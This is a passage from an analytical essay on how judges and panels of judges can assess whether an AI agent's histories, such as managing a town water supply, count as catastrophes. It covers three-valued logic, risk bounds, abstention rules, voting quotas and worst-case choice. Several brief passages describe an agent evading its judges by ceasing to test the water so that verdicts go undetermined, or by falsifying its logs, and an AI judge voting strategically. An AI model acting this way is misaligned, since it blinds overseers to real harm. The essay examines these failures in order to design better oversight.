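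Engineers have begun to apply monitors to language models. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a system that treats a conversation as a sequence of events, turns the messages into yes-or-no statements, and checks rules about what has happened so far. The survey presents such monitoring as a supplement to proofs about whole systems, which are impractical for language models at present. According to the survey, these rules can easily express "an alarm sounds within k steps", but a cap on the rate of false alarms over a moving period needs a logic that can handle numbers.

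All these methods start from basic statements that are true or false at each step. If one such statement is "the water made people seriously ill", a monitor cannot handle borderline cases.

### Logic for borderline histories

Kleene's strong truth tables allow for basic statements that are neither true nor false. The philosophers Stephan Körner and Michael Tye applied them to vague words. "Not" turns yes into no and no into yes, and leaves undetermined as it is. The tables for "and" and "or" are as follows (the order of A and B makes no difference):

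| A | B | A and B | A or B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Undetermined | Undetermined | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Undetermined | No | No | Undetermined |
| No | No | No | No |

A compound statement has a definite value whenever its definite parts are enough to determine it. If a year included a mass poisoning and a borderline outage, "the poisoning or the outage was a catastrophe" is true. Kleene's weak tables would be a bad choice for a catastrophe judge because they make a compound undetermined whenever any part is, so they would give no verdict on that year.

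Suppose it is undetermined whether the long outage was a catastrophe. Kleene's strong tables then make "it was a catastrophe or it was not" undetermined too. A supervaluationist calls that sentence true, because it is true on every way of making "catastrophe" precise. "It was a catastrophe and it was not" is undetermined for Kleene and false for the supervaluationist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who find the classical laws plausible will balk at Kleene's answers. However, the supervaluationist has to accept that an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its parts is.

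LTL3 gives the same result as supervaluationism here, with possible continuations in place of precisifications. Before anything has happened, it is undetermined whether the pump will ever be on and whether it will ever be off. But "the pump will at some point be on, or it will at some point be off" is already true. "There will at some point be a complaint, or the chlorine will at some point run out" also has two undetermined parts, but it is itself undetermined. As Amjad and colleagues explain with formulas of the same form, no truth table can give the right answer in both cases. They suggest treating LTL3's third verdict as the absence of a truth value.

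Kleene's tables are easier for a safety judge to use, because the verdict on a compound statement can be worked out from the verdicts on its parts. They never give a definite verdict that a supervaluationist would reject, since they give one only where the undetermined parts could not change it. But they leave too many statements undetermined. Suppose the operator must file a report after any catastrophe, and also after any outage that was not a catastrophe. The operator must then file one after the long outage, whether or not it was a catastrophe, but the tables leave this undetermined. They also fail to preserve Fine's penumbral connections, because "if the short outage was a catastrophe, so was the long one" comes out undetermined when both of its parts are. Wang (2018), in *Three-valued semantic pluralism*, proposes a three-valued theory on which a vague language has more than one correct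 interpretation, and argues that it can capture such connections with suitable conditionals.

### A lower and an upper bound on risk

A judge who abstains on some histories still tells the designer something about a policy's risk. Counting every undetermined history as harmless gives the lowest risk the policy could have, and counting every one as a catastrophe gives the highest:

lower bound = Σ P(h | π, μ), over all histories h with the verdict "yes"

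upper bound = lower bound + Σ P(h | π, μ), over all histories h with the verdict "undetermined"

The risk will lie between these bounds however the judge might later resolve the undetermined histories. The gap between the bounds is the probability that the policy produces a history on which the judge abstains.

With a risk limit δ, a policy is surely safe if its upper bound is at most δ, and surely unsafe if its lower bound is above δ. Otherwise it is unsettled. Suppose the judge is sure about clean running and mass poisoning but abstains on both outages.

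| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound | With a 1% limit | With a 0.1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0 | 10% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Q | 0 | 3% | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| R | 0.5% | 0.5% | Surely safe | Surely unsafe |

With the 1% limit, R is again the only policy to pass outright, as it was when "unsure" counted as yes. But the designer can now see that only "unsure" verdicts keep P and Q from passing, and which verdicts those are. Ruling that short outages are not catastrophes would make P surely safe under both limits, and the same ruling on long outages would make Q surely safe. Tightening the limit to 0.1% rejects R but doesn't change the results for P and Q. No limit could make P or Q surely unsafe, because neither ever produces a history that the judge is sure is a catastrophe.

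More testing would not help with P and Q. In 10,000 simulated years, P would cause about 1,000 short outages. Simulating a million years would estimate their rate more precisely, but the gap of about 10 percentage points would remain.

The bounds can be wider than necessary because they treat each history separately. The policy described earlier has a 2% chance of endangering dialysis patients and a separate 2% chance of causing widespread mild illness. If exactly one of these outcomes is a catastrophe on every precisification, but which one varies, the bounds are 0 and 4% even though the risk is always 2%. With a 1% limit, the policy counts as unsettled when it should count as surely unsafe. The designer has to calculate the policy's risk on each precisification to find this out.

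Training an agent to keep only the lower bound within the limit would be dangerous. The agent could stop testing the water, so that a clear case of poisoning became an unexplained wave of illness and the judge abstained. This would reduce the lower bound without making anybody safer. The upper bound would stay the same, because it counts a history in full whether the verdict is "yes" or "undetermined".

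### When it pays to abstain

A judge who abstains on everything gives every policy a lower bound of 0% and an upper bound of 100%, so abstaining has to be penalised. Engineers face the same problem with classifiers that have a reject option, which lets them decline to classify an input. The standard solution is Chow's rule, from 1970.

Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the judge gives a history a probability p of being a catastrophe, answering "yes" costs 1 − p on average and answering "no" costs p. Abstaining is the cheapest choice when both of these are above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes:

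- answer "yes" if p > 1 − c;
- abstain if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c;
- answer "no" if p < c.

If judge B's scores are probabilities and c = 0.2, B should abstain on the long outage, which B scored 0.6. B's score of 0.2 for the short outage is just high enough to abstain there too. The judge doesn't need an exact probability for clear cases, since anything above 0.8 leads to "yes". If c is above 0.5, the judge should never abstain, because the likelier answer has an expected penalty of at most 0.5.

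Missing a catastrophe is usually much worse than raising a false alarm. If the loss is 500 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.2 for abstaining, the judge should abstain whenever p, the probability of a catastrophe, is between 0.2/500 (0.04%) and 1 − 0.2 (80%). The judge therefore needs strong evidence to answer "yes" and near certainty to answer "no".

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) also allows the penalty for abstaining to differ from case to case. When the designer is reviewing simulated histories, passing one on to a panel of engineers may carry a penalty of only 0.2, so a judge with a probability of 0.6 should abstain. When contamination is spreading, the delay might raise the penalty to 0.45. If the two kinds of error carry equal penalties, the same judge should then answer "yes".

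Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. The costs are usually unknown as well. The paper's method avoids both problems by limiting how often the classifier may abstain. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) shows that when a classifier's probabilities may be wrong, the best rule for abstaining depends on how far they are from the true ones. A judge who is confident but badly calibrated should therefore abstain in some cases where Chow's rule would have the judge answer, but it is difficult to know which cases those are.

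Chow's rule also assumes that each history has a right answer. There is one for an unfinished history that will eventually get a verdict, and for an illness with an unknown cause. An epistemicist would say there is also a right answer about whether forty mild illnesses are a catastrophe. But if this is indeterminate, then neither "yes" nor "no" is an error, and the rule has no penalty for either. A supervaluationist judge abstains in that case because neither answer is true, even if the penalty for abstaining is high.

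### The agent still has to act

An obvious objection is that an agent, unlike a judge, can't abstain. Bauer and colleagues make clear that runtime verification only detects violations. If the water agent finds contamination near the old main and does nothing, the main stays open.

The bounds do not determine which action to choose either. In the earlier example of the contaminated main, if the judge abstains on long outages, the risk is between 0% and 100% for closing the main, exactly 50% for leaving it open, and between 10% and 60% for flushing it. These ranges overlap, so somebody still has to decide how to choose, and one might conclude that the judge should have answered yes or no.

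One reply is that judging and choosing are separate tasks. If the judge records "undetermined", the designer can treat the case as a catastrophe when it involves a hospital's water but not when it involves a car wash. If the judge records every doubtful case as a catastrophe, nobody can tell from the record which cases were doubtful. There is often time to act on an "undetermined" verdict. In Christiano's model, the judge works during training, when an undetermined transcript can go to a second judge or wait for a laboratory result. Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers do something similar within seconds by sending doubtful exchanges to a more accurate classifier.

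The designer can also write rules that apply while a verdict is undetermined. De Giacomo and colleagues describe "metaconstraints", rules that depend on the status of other rules. One type applies only while another rule has a particular status, such as "temporarily broken". Another type takes effect once a rule is permanently broken and requires the agent to make up for it. For the water supply, the designer could require the agent to keep the hospital's reserve tank full while the verdict on the main is undetermined.

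These replies are good reasons to record abstentions, but the designer still has to decide in advance how to treat undetermined histories by default, because the agent may have to act at once when every option leads to one.

### The blurred edge of "undetermined"

The other main objection, which Fine's three-way verdict also faced, is that the boundaries of "undetermined" are vague too. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. If the judge adds one verdict for cases on the border between "no" and "undetermined", and another for cases on the border between "undetermined" and "yes", the two boundaries become four. Adding verdicts for those boundaries makes eight, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no finite number of divisions seems adequate.

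Tye answers by describing the three values in language that is itself vague, so "undetermined" has no exact starting point. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury goes further, holding that vague words have no boundaries at all. He compares them to magnetic poles that things are drawn towards, rather than pigeonholes that things fit into. Either view may be right about language, but a judge still has to record one of three verdicts.

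Collins argues in *On the Borders of Vagueness and the Vagueness of Borders* that supervaluationism fails to deal with higher-order vagueness and that fuzzy logic may do better. It is far from clear that fuzzy logic does, because even if scores rise smoothly from 0 to 1, there is still a first death toll that scores exactly 1, and a sharp line there seems no more natural.

The objection doesn't apply to unfinished histories, because LTL3 defines "inconclusive" exactly. Either a prefix has continuations of both kinds or it doesn't.

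In practice, the judge can mark borderline histories "undetermined". Changing a "yes" to "undetermined" can only reduce the lower bound, and changing a "no" to "undetermined" can only raise the upper bound. If the judge answers "yes" or "no" only where there is no doubt at all, including doubt about whether the case is doubtful, the bounds will still contain the risk on every reasonable way of drawing the line around "catastrophe". The judge's lines are sharp, but they are working conventions, and nobody has to believe that the meaning of "catastrophe" sets a boundary there.

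However, wide margins make the bounds less useful. Suppose that in 4% of years under policy R, the water runs brown for an afternoon and nobody falls ill. If the judge counts these years as "no", R's risk is 0.5%, and R is surely safe under a 1% limit. If the judge calls them undetermined, the risk is between 0.5% and 4.5%, and R's safety is unsettled, like that of P and Q.

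## Letting several judges vote

A judge who is unsure about a history can pass it to a second judge, and a careful designer may want a panel to read every history. The simplest way to combine several verdicts into one is to count votes. Under a quota rule, a history counts as a catastrophe if at least k of the n judges say it is one. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) analyses a general version in which different questions can have different quotas.

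With three judges, the veto rule requires one yes, the majority rule two and the unanimity rule three. This assumes that every judge answers, since abstentions and ties complicate the count. Suppose judges A, B and C each say yes to any history they score at 0.5 or more. Then only C says yes to the short outage, B and C say yes to the long outage, and all three say yes to the mass poisoning.

| Rule | Risk of P | Risk of Q | Risk of R | Policies within a 1% limit |
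| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | R |
| Majority | 0 | 3% | 0.5% | P and R |
| Unanimity | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | P, Q and R |

Raising the quota can never raise a policy's risk, because any history that meets a quota of three yes votes also meets a quota of two. For a panel that answers "undetermined" whenever its members disagree, the unanimity figure is the lower bound on risk and the veto figure is the upper bound. American juries work in much the same way. According to Povilonis (2026), forty-nine states require unanimity in serious criminal cases both to convict and to acquit, and a jury that cannot agree is hung.

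The veto rule suits a panel whose members know different things. If the reserve tank ran dry and only one judge knows that it served the dialysis ward, outvoting that judge would be a mistake. The rule also protects people whom only one judge considers, but it lets one careless judge make any policy fail.

No amount of good service makes up for exceeding a risk limit, so one might require a unanimous vote before counting a harm towards it, and handle disputed harms through the agent's reward. But a single judge who misreads the log could then stop a mass poisoning from being counted as a catastrophe. A majority vote protects against one judge's mistake in either direction. However, it gives yes and no votes equal weight, which is hard to justify if missing a catastrophe is much worse than a false alarm.

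### Error rates for three judges

Suppose every history has a right answer, and each judge misses 20% of catastrophes and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless histories. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake doesn't change the chance that another judge will make it.

The veto rule misses a catastrophe only if all three judges do, which has a chance of 0.2³ = 0.8%. It raises a false alarm unless all three correctly say no, so the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%. The majority rule misses a catastrophe if two or three judges do:

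3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives the majority vote a false alarm rate of 0.7%. Requiring all three judges to agree means that a catastrophe is missed if even one judge misses it, and that a false alarm occurs only when all three judges raise one.

| Rule | Catastrophes missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One judge | 20% | 5% |
| Veto | 0.8% | 14.3% |
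| Majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 0.01% |

The majority rule produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge. Each of the other two rules reduces one kind of error but increases the other. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) describes the same trade-off for committees that approve projects. When more members must agree, the committee approves fewer bad projects but also rejects more good ones.

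False alarms matter a lot when the designer uses the panel to measure a policy's risk, because nearly all histories are harmless. Suppose policy R poisons the town in 0.5% of years, and the judges' errors are spread evenly over its histories. Under the veto rule, the panel would flag 14.7% of those histories. It would flag 14.3% even for a policy that never harmed anybody, so no policy could meet a 1% limit. The majority rule would flag 1.2% of R's histories, so R would narrowly fail. Unanimity would flag 0.3%, so R would pass, but so would a policy with a true risk of 1.9%.

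A designer who knew the error rates could correct for them, but the correction would have to be very accurate. If each judge's false-alarm rate were 4% instead of 5%, the veto rule's false-alarm rate would fall by almost three percentage points, much more than the whole risk limit.

### Condorcet's theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. As stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem assumes that all judges have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the majority on an odd-numbered panel is more likely to be right the larger the panel is, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each judge is right 80% of the time, the majority on a panel of three is right 89.6% of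 the time, on a panel of five 94.2%, and on a panel of nine 98.0%.

To catch rare catastrophes reliably, a majority vote needs judges who are right more than half the time on the catastrophes themselves. High overall accuracy doesn't ensure this, since a judge who said no to everything would judge 99.5% of policy R's histories correctly. If the harm is subtle and each judge misses 60% of cases, a majority of three misses 65% and a majority of nine misses 73%, so adding judges makes the vote less reliable. With nine such judges, the veto rule would miss only 1%, but if each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the panel would flag 37% of harmless histories.

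### The best quota

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) proves that majority rule makes the fewest errors if the judges are independent and equally accurate and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. Catastrophes are rare, so the two answers are not equally likely, which is a reason to require more yes votes before calling something a catastrophe. But missing a catastrophe does great harm, which is a reason to require fewer.

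Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, work out how to balance these considerations. In the notation used earlier for cautious classifiers, where a miss does harm m and a false alarm does harm c, the panel should say yes if

Σ wᵢxᵢ + ln(a / (1 − a)) + ln(m / c) > 0

Here xᵢ is 1 if judge i says yes and −1 if judge i says no, and a is the probability of a catastrophe before anybody votes. The weight wᵢ is ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is judge i's chance of being right. A judge who is right 95% of the time has a weight of 2.94, and one who is right 70% of the time has a weight of 0.85. If the last two terms cancel, the better judge should outvote three weaker ones, but not four.

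When all the judges are equally accurate, the formula reduces to a quota. A lower a raises the quota and a higher m lowers it. If the last two terms are large enough, the votes can't change the answer.

Nitzan and Paroush assume that a judge is as accurate about catastrophes as about harmless histories. That isn't true of the three judges in the table, but the same reasoning works for them. Suppose 0.5% of histories are catastrophes. If one judge votes yes and two vote no, the probability that the history is a catastrophe is about 0.36%. If a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the designer should block any history with a probability above about 0.2%, so one yes is enough. For these judges, the veto rule is best when a miss is more than about 280 times as bad as a false alarm, the majority rule is best from about 4 to 280 times, and unanimity is best below about 4 times.

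A designer could reasonably use the veto rule to decide what the agent may do and a higher quota to estimate how often it causes catastrophes. Blocking a harmless history has little downside, but a risk limit counts each false alarm as a full catastrophe, which is why no policy could pass it under the veto rule.

### When judges make the same mistakes

The weakest assumption behind letting several judges vote is that their errors are independent. A secret ballot stops judges from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that their errors can still have common causes. The judges read the same evidence and share a language and methods, and even a noisy room can distract all of them.

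Suppose one catastrophe in ten leaves no trace in the record, so every judge misses it, and each judge independently misses one in nine of the others. Each judge still misses 20% of all catastrophes.

| Rule | Missed, independent errors | Missed, partly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Veto | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| Majority | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| Unanimity | 48.8% | 36.8% |

Because the judges share evidence, the veto rule loses most of its protection, and no number of extra judges could bring its misses below 10%. Even a very large panel can be only as reliable as that shared evidence, so it doesn't reach the near certainty described by the jury theorem.

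The best quota changes too. If false alarms remain independent, the veto rule now beats the majority rule only when a miss is at least about 900 times as bad as a false alarm, up from 280. Shared errors are common among AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the best voting method depends on whether errors are shared by most judges or concentrated in a smaller group.

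Agreement can even be a bad sign. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts in which somebody may have captured the judges, for instance by bribing them. A unanimous conviction then looks suspicious, and the best rule may be to acquit when everyone votes to convict but convict when a few dissent. The paper gives the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an example. For the water supply, a unanimous no would be the worrying result. If the agent can falsify its own logs, three judges may find nothing wrong only because it has done so. Every quota rule would still count their agreement as the best possible evidence that the year was harmless.

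### Judges who differ in values

A judge has an error rate only if the question has a right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reliance on such answers the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. It causes no difficulty when judges disagree about a fact, such as whether the water or a virus made people ill. But suppose A and C agree on all the facts, and only C counts a short outage as a catastrophe, because of the danger to frail patients. A would then say that C raises a false alarm about every short outage under policy P, while C would say that A misses every one. Nobody can say which of them is wrong without a third standard.

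If some moral views are simply mistaken, the theorems could apply, but measuring a judge's accuracy would require already knowing the moral truth. The encyclopedia also notes that a society could supply the right answer itself, if it did so before the vote. For example, if the town council has adopted a definition of "catastrophe", the judges can be wrong about how it applies.

A designer could instead ask each judge whether the year was a catastrophe for a particular group, such as dialysis patients, households or farmers. Each answer could then be right or wrong. But the quota would determine how many groups a disaster has to reach before it counts as a catastrophe, and that number can't be settled by calculating accuracy.

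When judges disagree about values, arguments for a quota have to be about fairness, such as giving each judge an equal say or protecting a minority. Adding judges also no longer adds evidence. If two new judges with A's standard joined the panel, the majority verdict on the long outage would change from yes to no, even though nobody had learned anything new about it.

### Voting on histories or on policies

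So far the judges have voted on histories, and the designer has added up the probabilities afterwards. Each judge could instead work out a policy's total risk and then vote on whether the policy is safe. The two methods can give different results, as they did for the policy with a 2% chance of endangering dialysis patients and a separate 2% chance of widespread mild illness. Two judges who each counted only one of these outcomes as a catastrophe, and a different one, both called the policy unsafe, yet it passed when the unanimity rule applied to each history.

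The majority rule can do the same with three judges. Suppose the policy also has a 2% chance of a chlorine spill that kills the fish in the river, the only harm the third judge counts as a catastrophe. Suppose too that no two of these harms happen in the same year. With a 1% limit, every judge calls the policy unsafe. But no history gets more than one yes vote out of three, so under the majority rule the policy's risk is zero.

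Voting on each kind of history can also reject a policy that every judge would pass. Suppose three kinds of history each have a probability of 0.5%, and a different pair of the three judges objects to each. Every judge then objects to two kinds and finds a risk of 1%, which is just within the limit. But a majority objects to each of the three kinds, so the total risk under the vote is 1.5% and the policy fails.

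Under the veto rule, the panel flags everything that any judge flags, so the combined risk can never be lower than any one judge's figure, while under unanimity it can never be higher. Under the majority rule, the combined risk can be higher than every judge's figure or lower than all of them.

As before, none of this can happen if the judges rank the histories in the same order, as A, B and C do. The majority then always agrees with B, whether the panel votes on histories or on policies.

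Where the orders conflict, the right choice seems to depend on why the judges disagree. If they may be mistaken about facts, voting on each history lets them correct one another's errors before anyone adds up the risks. If they have different values, there are no errors to correct, and it is hard to see why a policy that every judge rejects should pass. However, Christiano's training method requires a verdict on each transcript, so a designer who uses it has to combine the judges' views history by history. The designer can then ask each judge about the finished policy as a check.

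Graded scores raise a similar problem. If three judges give a history 0.45, 0.45 and 0.9, the average is 0.6, which is above a cut-off of 0.5. But if each judge applies the cut-off before voting, only one votes yes, so the majority rule gives a no. With scores of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.1, the average is 0.4, which is below the cut-off, but two judges vote yes. When the number of judges is odd, the majority rule is the same as comparing the middle score, or median, with the cut-off. The veto rule compares the highest score with the cut-off, and the unanimity rule compares the lowest.

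The average uses how strongly each judge feels, which a vote ignores. But it also lets one judge decide the result by exaggerating. If two judges report 0.3, the third can push the average over 0.5 by reporting 1. Jury theorems for the two methods show that the average of many independent estimates approaches the truth if the judges are right on average, and that the median grade does so if they are not much more likely to err in one direction than the other. Both conditions are doubtful for real catastrophes, because when a history deserves a 1, a judge's score can only be right or too low.

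### The discursive dilemma

Legal scholars noticed the same problem in courts with several judges. It also affects Christiano's oracle, which marks a transcript only if the decision is catastrophically bad and the observations are plausible. Three judges might vote as follows.

| Judge | Bad decision? | Plausible observations? | Catastrophe? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Yes | No | No |
| Second | No | Yes | No |
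| Third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each judge is consistent, majority votes can accept every condition for a conclusion and still reject the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. In one of their examples, employees vote on whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. But every employee rejects one of these claims, so they all oppose the purchase.

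The policy with three separate 2% risks is a version of this with "or" in place of "and". It is unsafe if any of its three kinds of harm is a catastrophe. Every judge says the policy is unsafe, even though a majority says of each kind of harm that it is not a catastrophe.

A panel can vote on the conditions and deduce the conclusion, or vote on the conclusion directly. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) compares such procedures by how often they make each kind of error. Suppose three independent judges are each right 80% of the time about each of two conditions. When both conditions hold, voting on the conditions correctly identifies the catastrophe 80% of the time, and voting on the conclusion does so 70% of the time. When only one holds, voting on the conditions gives a false alarm 9.3% of the time, and voting on the conclusion 6.9%. So even when there is a right answer, the choice of procedure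 again depends on how bad each kind of error is. It also depends on which question the judges answer best. For example, a judge might easily recognise a disaster but be poor at saying which decision caused it.

Could a cleverer voting rule avoid the dilemma? List and Pettit prove that the difficulty goes well beyond majority voting. They consider panels of two or more judges who must answer at least two separate questions and say whether both answers are yes. No rule for combining their votes can meet all of these conditions:

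- it works for every combination of consistent individual opinions;
- it gives every judge the same weight;
- it treats all questions alike, deciding each one only by the votes on that question;
- it always gives a full and consistent set of answers, including everything that follows from them.

The designer has to choose which condition to give up. They can drop equal weight and appoint one judge to settle conflicts, or drop equal treatment of questions and have the judges vote on some questions and deduce the answers to the others. Dietrich and List discuss rules that take the questions in sequence. For the policy with three risks, the outcome depends on that sequence. The policy counts as safe if the judges vote first on the three kinds of harm, but unsafe if they vote first on the policy itself.

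The first condition is unnecessary if the judges' opinions are similar enough in structure. List proved that the majority rule is consistent when an odd number of judges can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The panel then always agrees with the judge in the middle, just as the panel of A, B and C agrees with B.

A panel could also leave some questions unanswered, but the benefit is limited. Dokow and Holzman (2010), in *Aggregation of binary evaluations with abstentions*, study rules that settle each question separately. They show that where the links between questions would force a panel that can't abstain to always follow the same judge, allowing abstentions leads only to oligarchy. In an oligarchy, the panel adopts the answer of a fixed group of judges when they all agree, and otherwise abstains. If every judge must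 count equally, that group is the whole panel, so the panel can answer yes or no only when it is unanimous.

This gives a sensible result for the policy with three risks. The panel abstains on each of the three kinds of harm but declares the policy unsafe, since all the judges agree that it is. A supervaluationist would say the same if the three judges were precisifications. But a panel with varied opinions will abstain very often, and the designer must still decide how the agent should treat undetermined histories.

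### Voting with the count in mind

The calculations above also assume that judges vote for what they believe, but a judge who wants the panel to be right may have a reason not to. Under the unanimity rule, a judge's vote affects the outcome only if everyone else votes yes. A judge who finds no sign of a catastrophe may therefore reason that, if their vote matters, their two colleagues have found something, and it would be safer to agree with them.

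With the error rates in the first table, this reasoning is correct as long as the other two judges vote honestly. If 0.5% of histories are catastrophes, the probability of a catastrophe given two yes votes and the judge's own doubts is 21%. When a miss is 500 times as bad as a false alarm, the judge should vote yes. But if all three judges reasoned this way, they would vote yes on everything and their votes would carry no information.

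In the stable outcome, judges who find no sign of a catastrophe vote yes about 66% of the time, which is just often enough to make each of them indifferent between the two votes. The panel then misses 19% of catastrophes and raises false alarms on 31% of harmless histories, whereas judges who voted honestly under unanimity would almost never raise a false alarm. With twelve such judges, the false-alarm rate is 42%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) reached the same kind of result for criminal juries in *Convicting the Innocent*. In their model, requiring unanimity can make both kinds of error likely, and a larger jury may convict more innocent defendants.

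Strategic voting is partly the result of a badly chosen quota. With these costs, the veto rule is the best one, and it gives the judges no reason to vote against what they see. A judge's vote matters only if the other two say no, and even then a judge who sees signs of a catastrophe should say yes and one who sees none should say no.

People seem to vote strategically to some extent. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six on a task like a jury's. When the rule was unanimity, many subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the model predicts. The groups' decisions fitted the model less well than the individual votes did.

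Real juries also talk before they vote and can end without a verdict. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds each of these features to the model and finds conditions under which jurors vote honestly and unanimity performs better than any other voting rule. Talking also helps a catastrophe panel, because a judge who knows about the dialysis ward can tell the others and no longer needs a veto. But it also gives the judges more evidence in common, including any that is misleading.

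It is unclear how much of this applies to automated judges. A classifier that scores one history at a time does not account for how the other judges will vote. A language model that is told the quota could reason like Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors, so it may be wise to withhold the quota from it.

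## Guarding against the worst plausible judge

A vote lets most of the judges overrule the rest, and the judge they overrule may be the one who is right. A more demanding definition calls a policy safe only if it is safe according to every judge the designer cannot rule out. These judges form the plausible set. With a risk limit δ, a policy π is safe in environment μ if

max P(J(h) = 1 | π, μ), over all judges J in the plausible set, is at most δ.

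Here P(J(h) = 1 | π, μ) is the probability that the policy produces a history that judge J calls a catastrophe. The designer has to decide which judges belong in the plausible set, but doesn't have to say how likely each one is to be right. The same idea gives a rule for choosing between policies, called maximin. The designer picks the policy whose worst result over the plausible set is best.

### One judge's risk or anybody's

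The veto rule also protects every judge, but it applies to each history separately, so it limits the chance that at least one judge objects. Suppose ten judges each object to 1% of a policy's histories, with no two objecting to the same one. Each judge puts the risk at 1%, but the chance that at least one objects is 10%. With a 1% limit, the policy is safe by the worst judge's estimate but has ten times the risk that the veto rule allows.

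The chance that at least one judge objects can be as high as the sum of all the judges' risks. If the judges rank the histories alike and use the same cut-off, as A, B and C do, the worst judge objects whenever any other judge does, so the chance equals the worst judge's risk.

Which figure to limit seems to depend on why the judges disagree. If they disagree about a matter of fact and exactly one of the ten is right, the true risk is 1% whichever judge that is, and 10% overstates it. But if the judges represent ten groups of residents with different things to lose, some group suffers what it considers a catastrophe in one year out of ten, which the 1% figure does not reflect.

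With graded scores, looking at the worst judge can change which policy is safest. The table gives the average score over the worst 1% of histories (the CVaR) according to each judge.

| Scores used | Policy P | Policy Q | Policy R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Judge B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Judge C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average of the three judges | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Harshest judge | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

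R is safest on the harshest judge's scores, although P was safest on the averaged scores. The judges agree about R's only harm, but judge C scores the outages under P and Q well above the average. Like the cautious yes-or-no rule, the worst-judge rule penalises disputed harms, so it favours R.

### The axioms behind maximin

The best-known formal argument for choosing by the worst case comes from economics. *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also holds 100 red and black balls, but in unknown proportions. A person wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on urn A. No single probability for urn B fits this pattern, because preferring urn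 A for both colours would require red and black each to have a probability below one half in urn B, and the two probabilities must sum to one.

In Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation, people know too little about urn B to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of probabilities and value each bet by its lowest expected utility over that set. If the set for red runs from 30% to 70%, they value either bet on urn B as only a 30% chance of the prize.

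They then prove that a person chooses in this way if and only if the person's preferences meet five conditions:

- the person can compare any two options, and the comparisons are consistent;
- if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same sure thing;
- if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixtures of the first and third are better than the second and some are worse;
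- an option that is at least as good as another however the facts turn out is at least as good overall;
- if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

A sixth condition, that the person is not indifferent between everything, makes the set of probabilities unique.

Only the second and fifth conditions are unusual. Standard theory uses a stronger version of the second, which requires the preference to survive mixing with any option, not just a sure thing. That version rules out any benefit from hedging, because it makes a mixture of two equally good bets exactly as good as each of them. But someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on in urn B has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is as good as a bet on urn A.

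For judges, the unknown fact is which judge is right. If the designer allows every assignment of probabilities to A, B and C, the rule depends only on the judge who rates a policy riskiest. If the designer instead thinks the chance that C is right is between 10% and 40%, the rule is milder. With a cut-off of 0.5, only C objects to policy P's short outages, so P's highest expected risk is 40% of the 10% risk by C's standard, or 4%.

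Hedging looks more doubtful when the options are policies. Suppose one policy has a 2% chance of endangering dialysis patients, and another has a 2% chance of causing widespread mild illness. One judge objects only to the first harm and another only to the second. With a 1% limit, both policies fail the worst-judge test. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of the year to choose between them passes, since each judge now sees a risk of 1%. But the chance of a harm that one of the judges objects to is still 2%, and after the toss, one judge will consider the chosen policy unsafe.

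### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build an idealised agent that uses maximin because it does not know how its world works. The agent begins with a list of world-models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from the history so far and the action just taken, and each has a starting weight that measures how plausible it is. At every step the agent then does the following:

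1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain weight.
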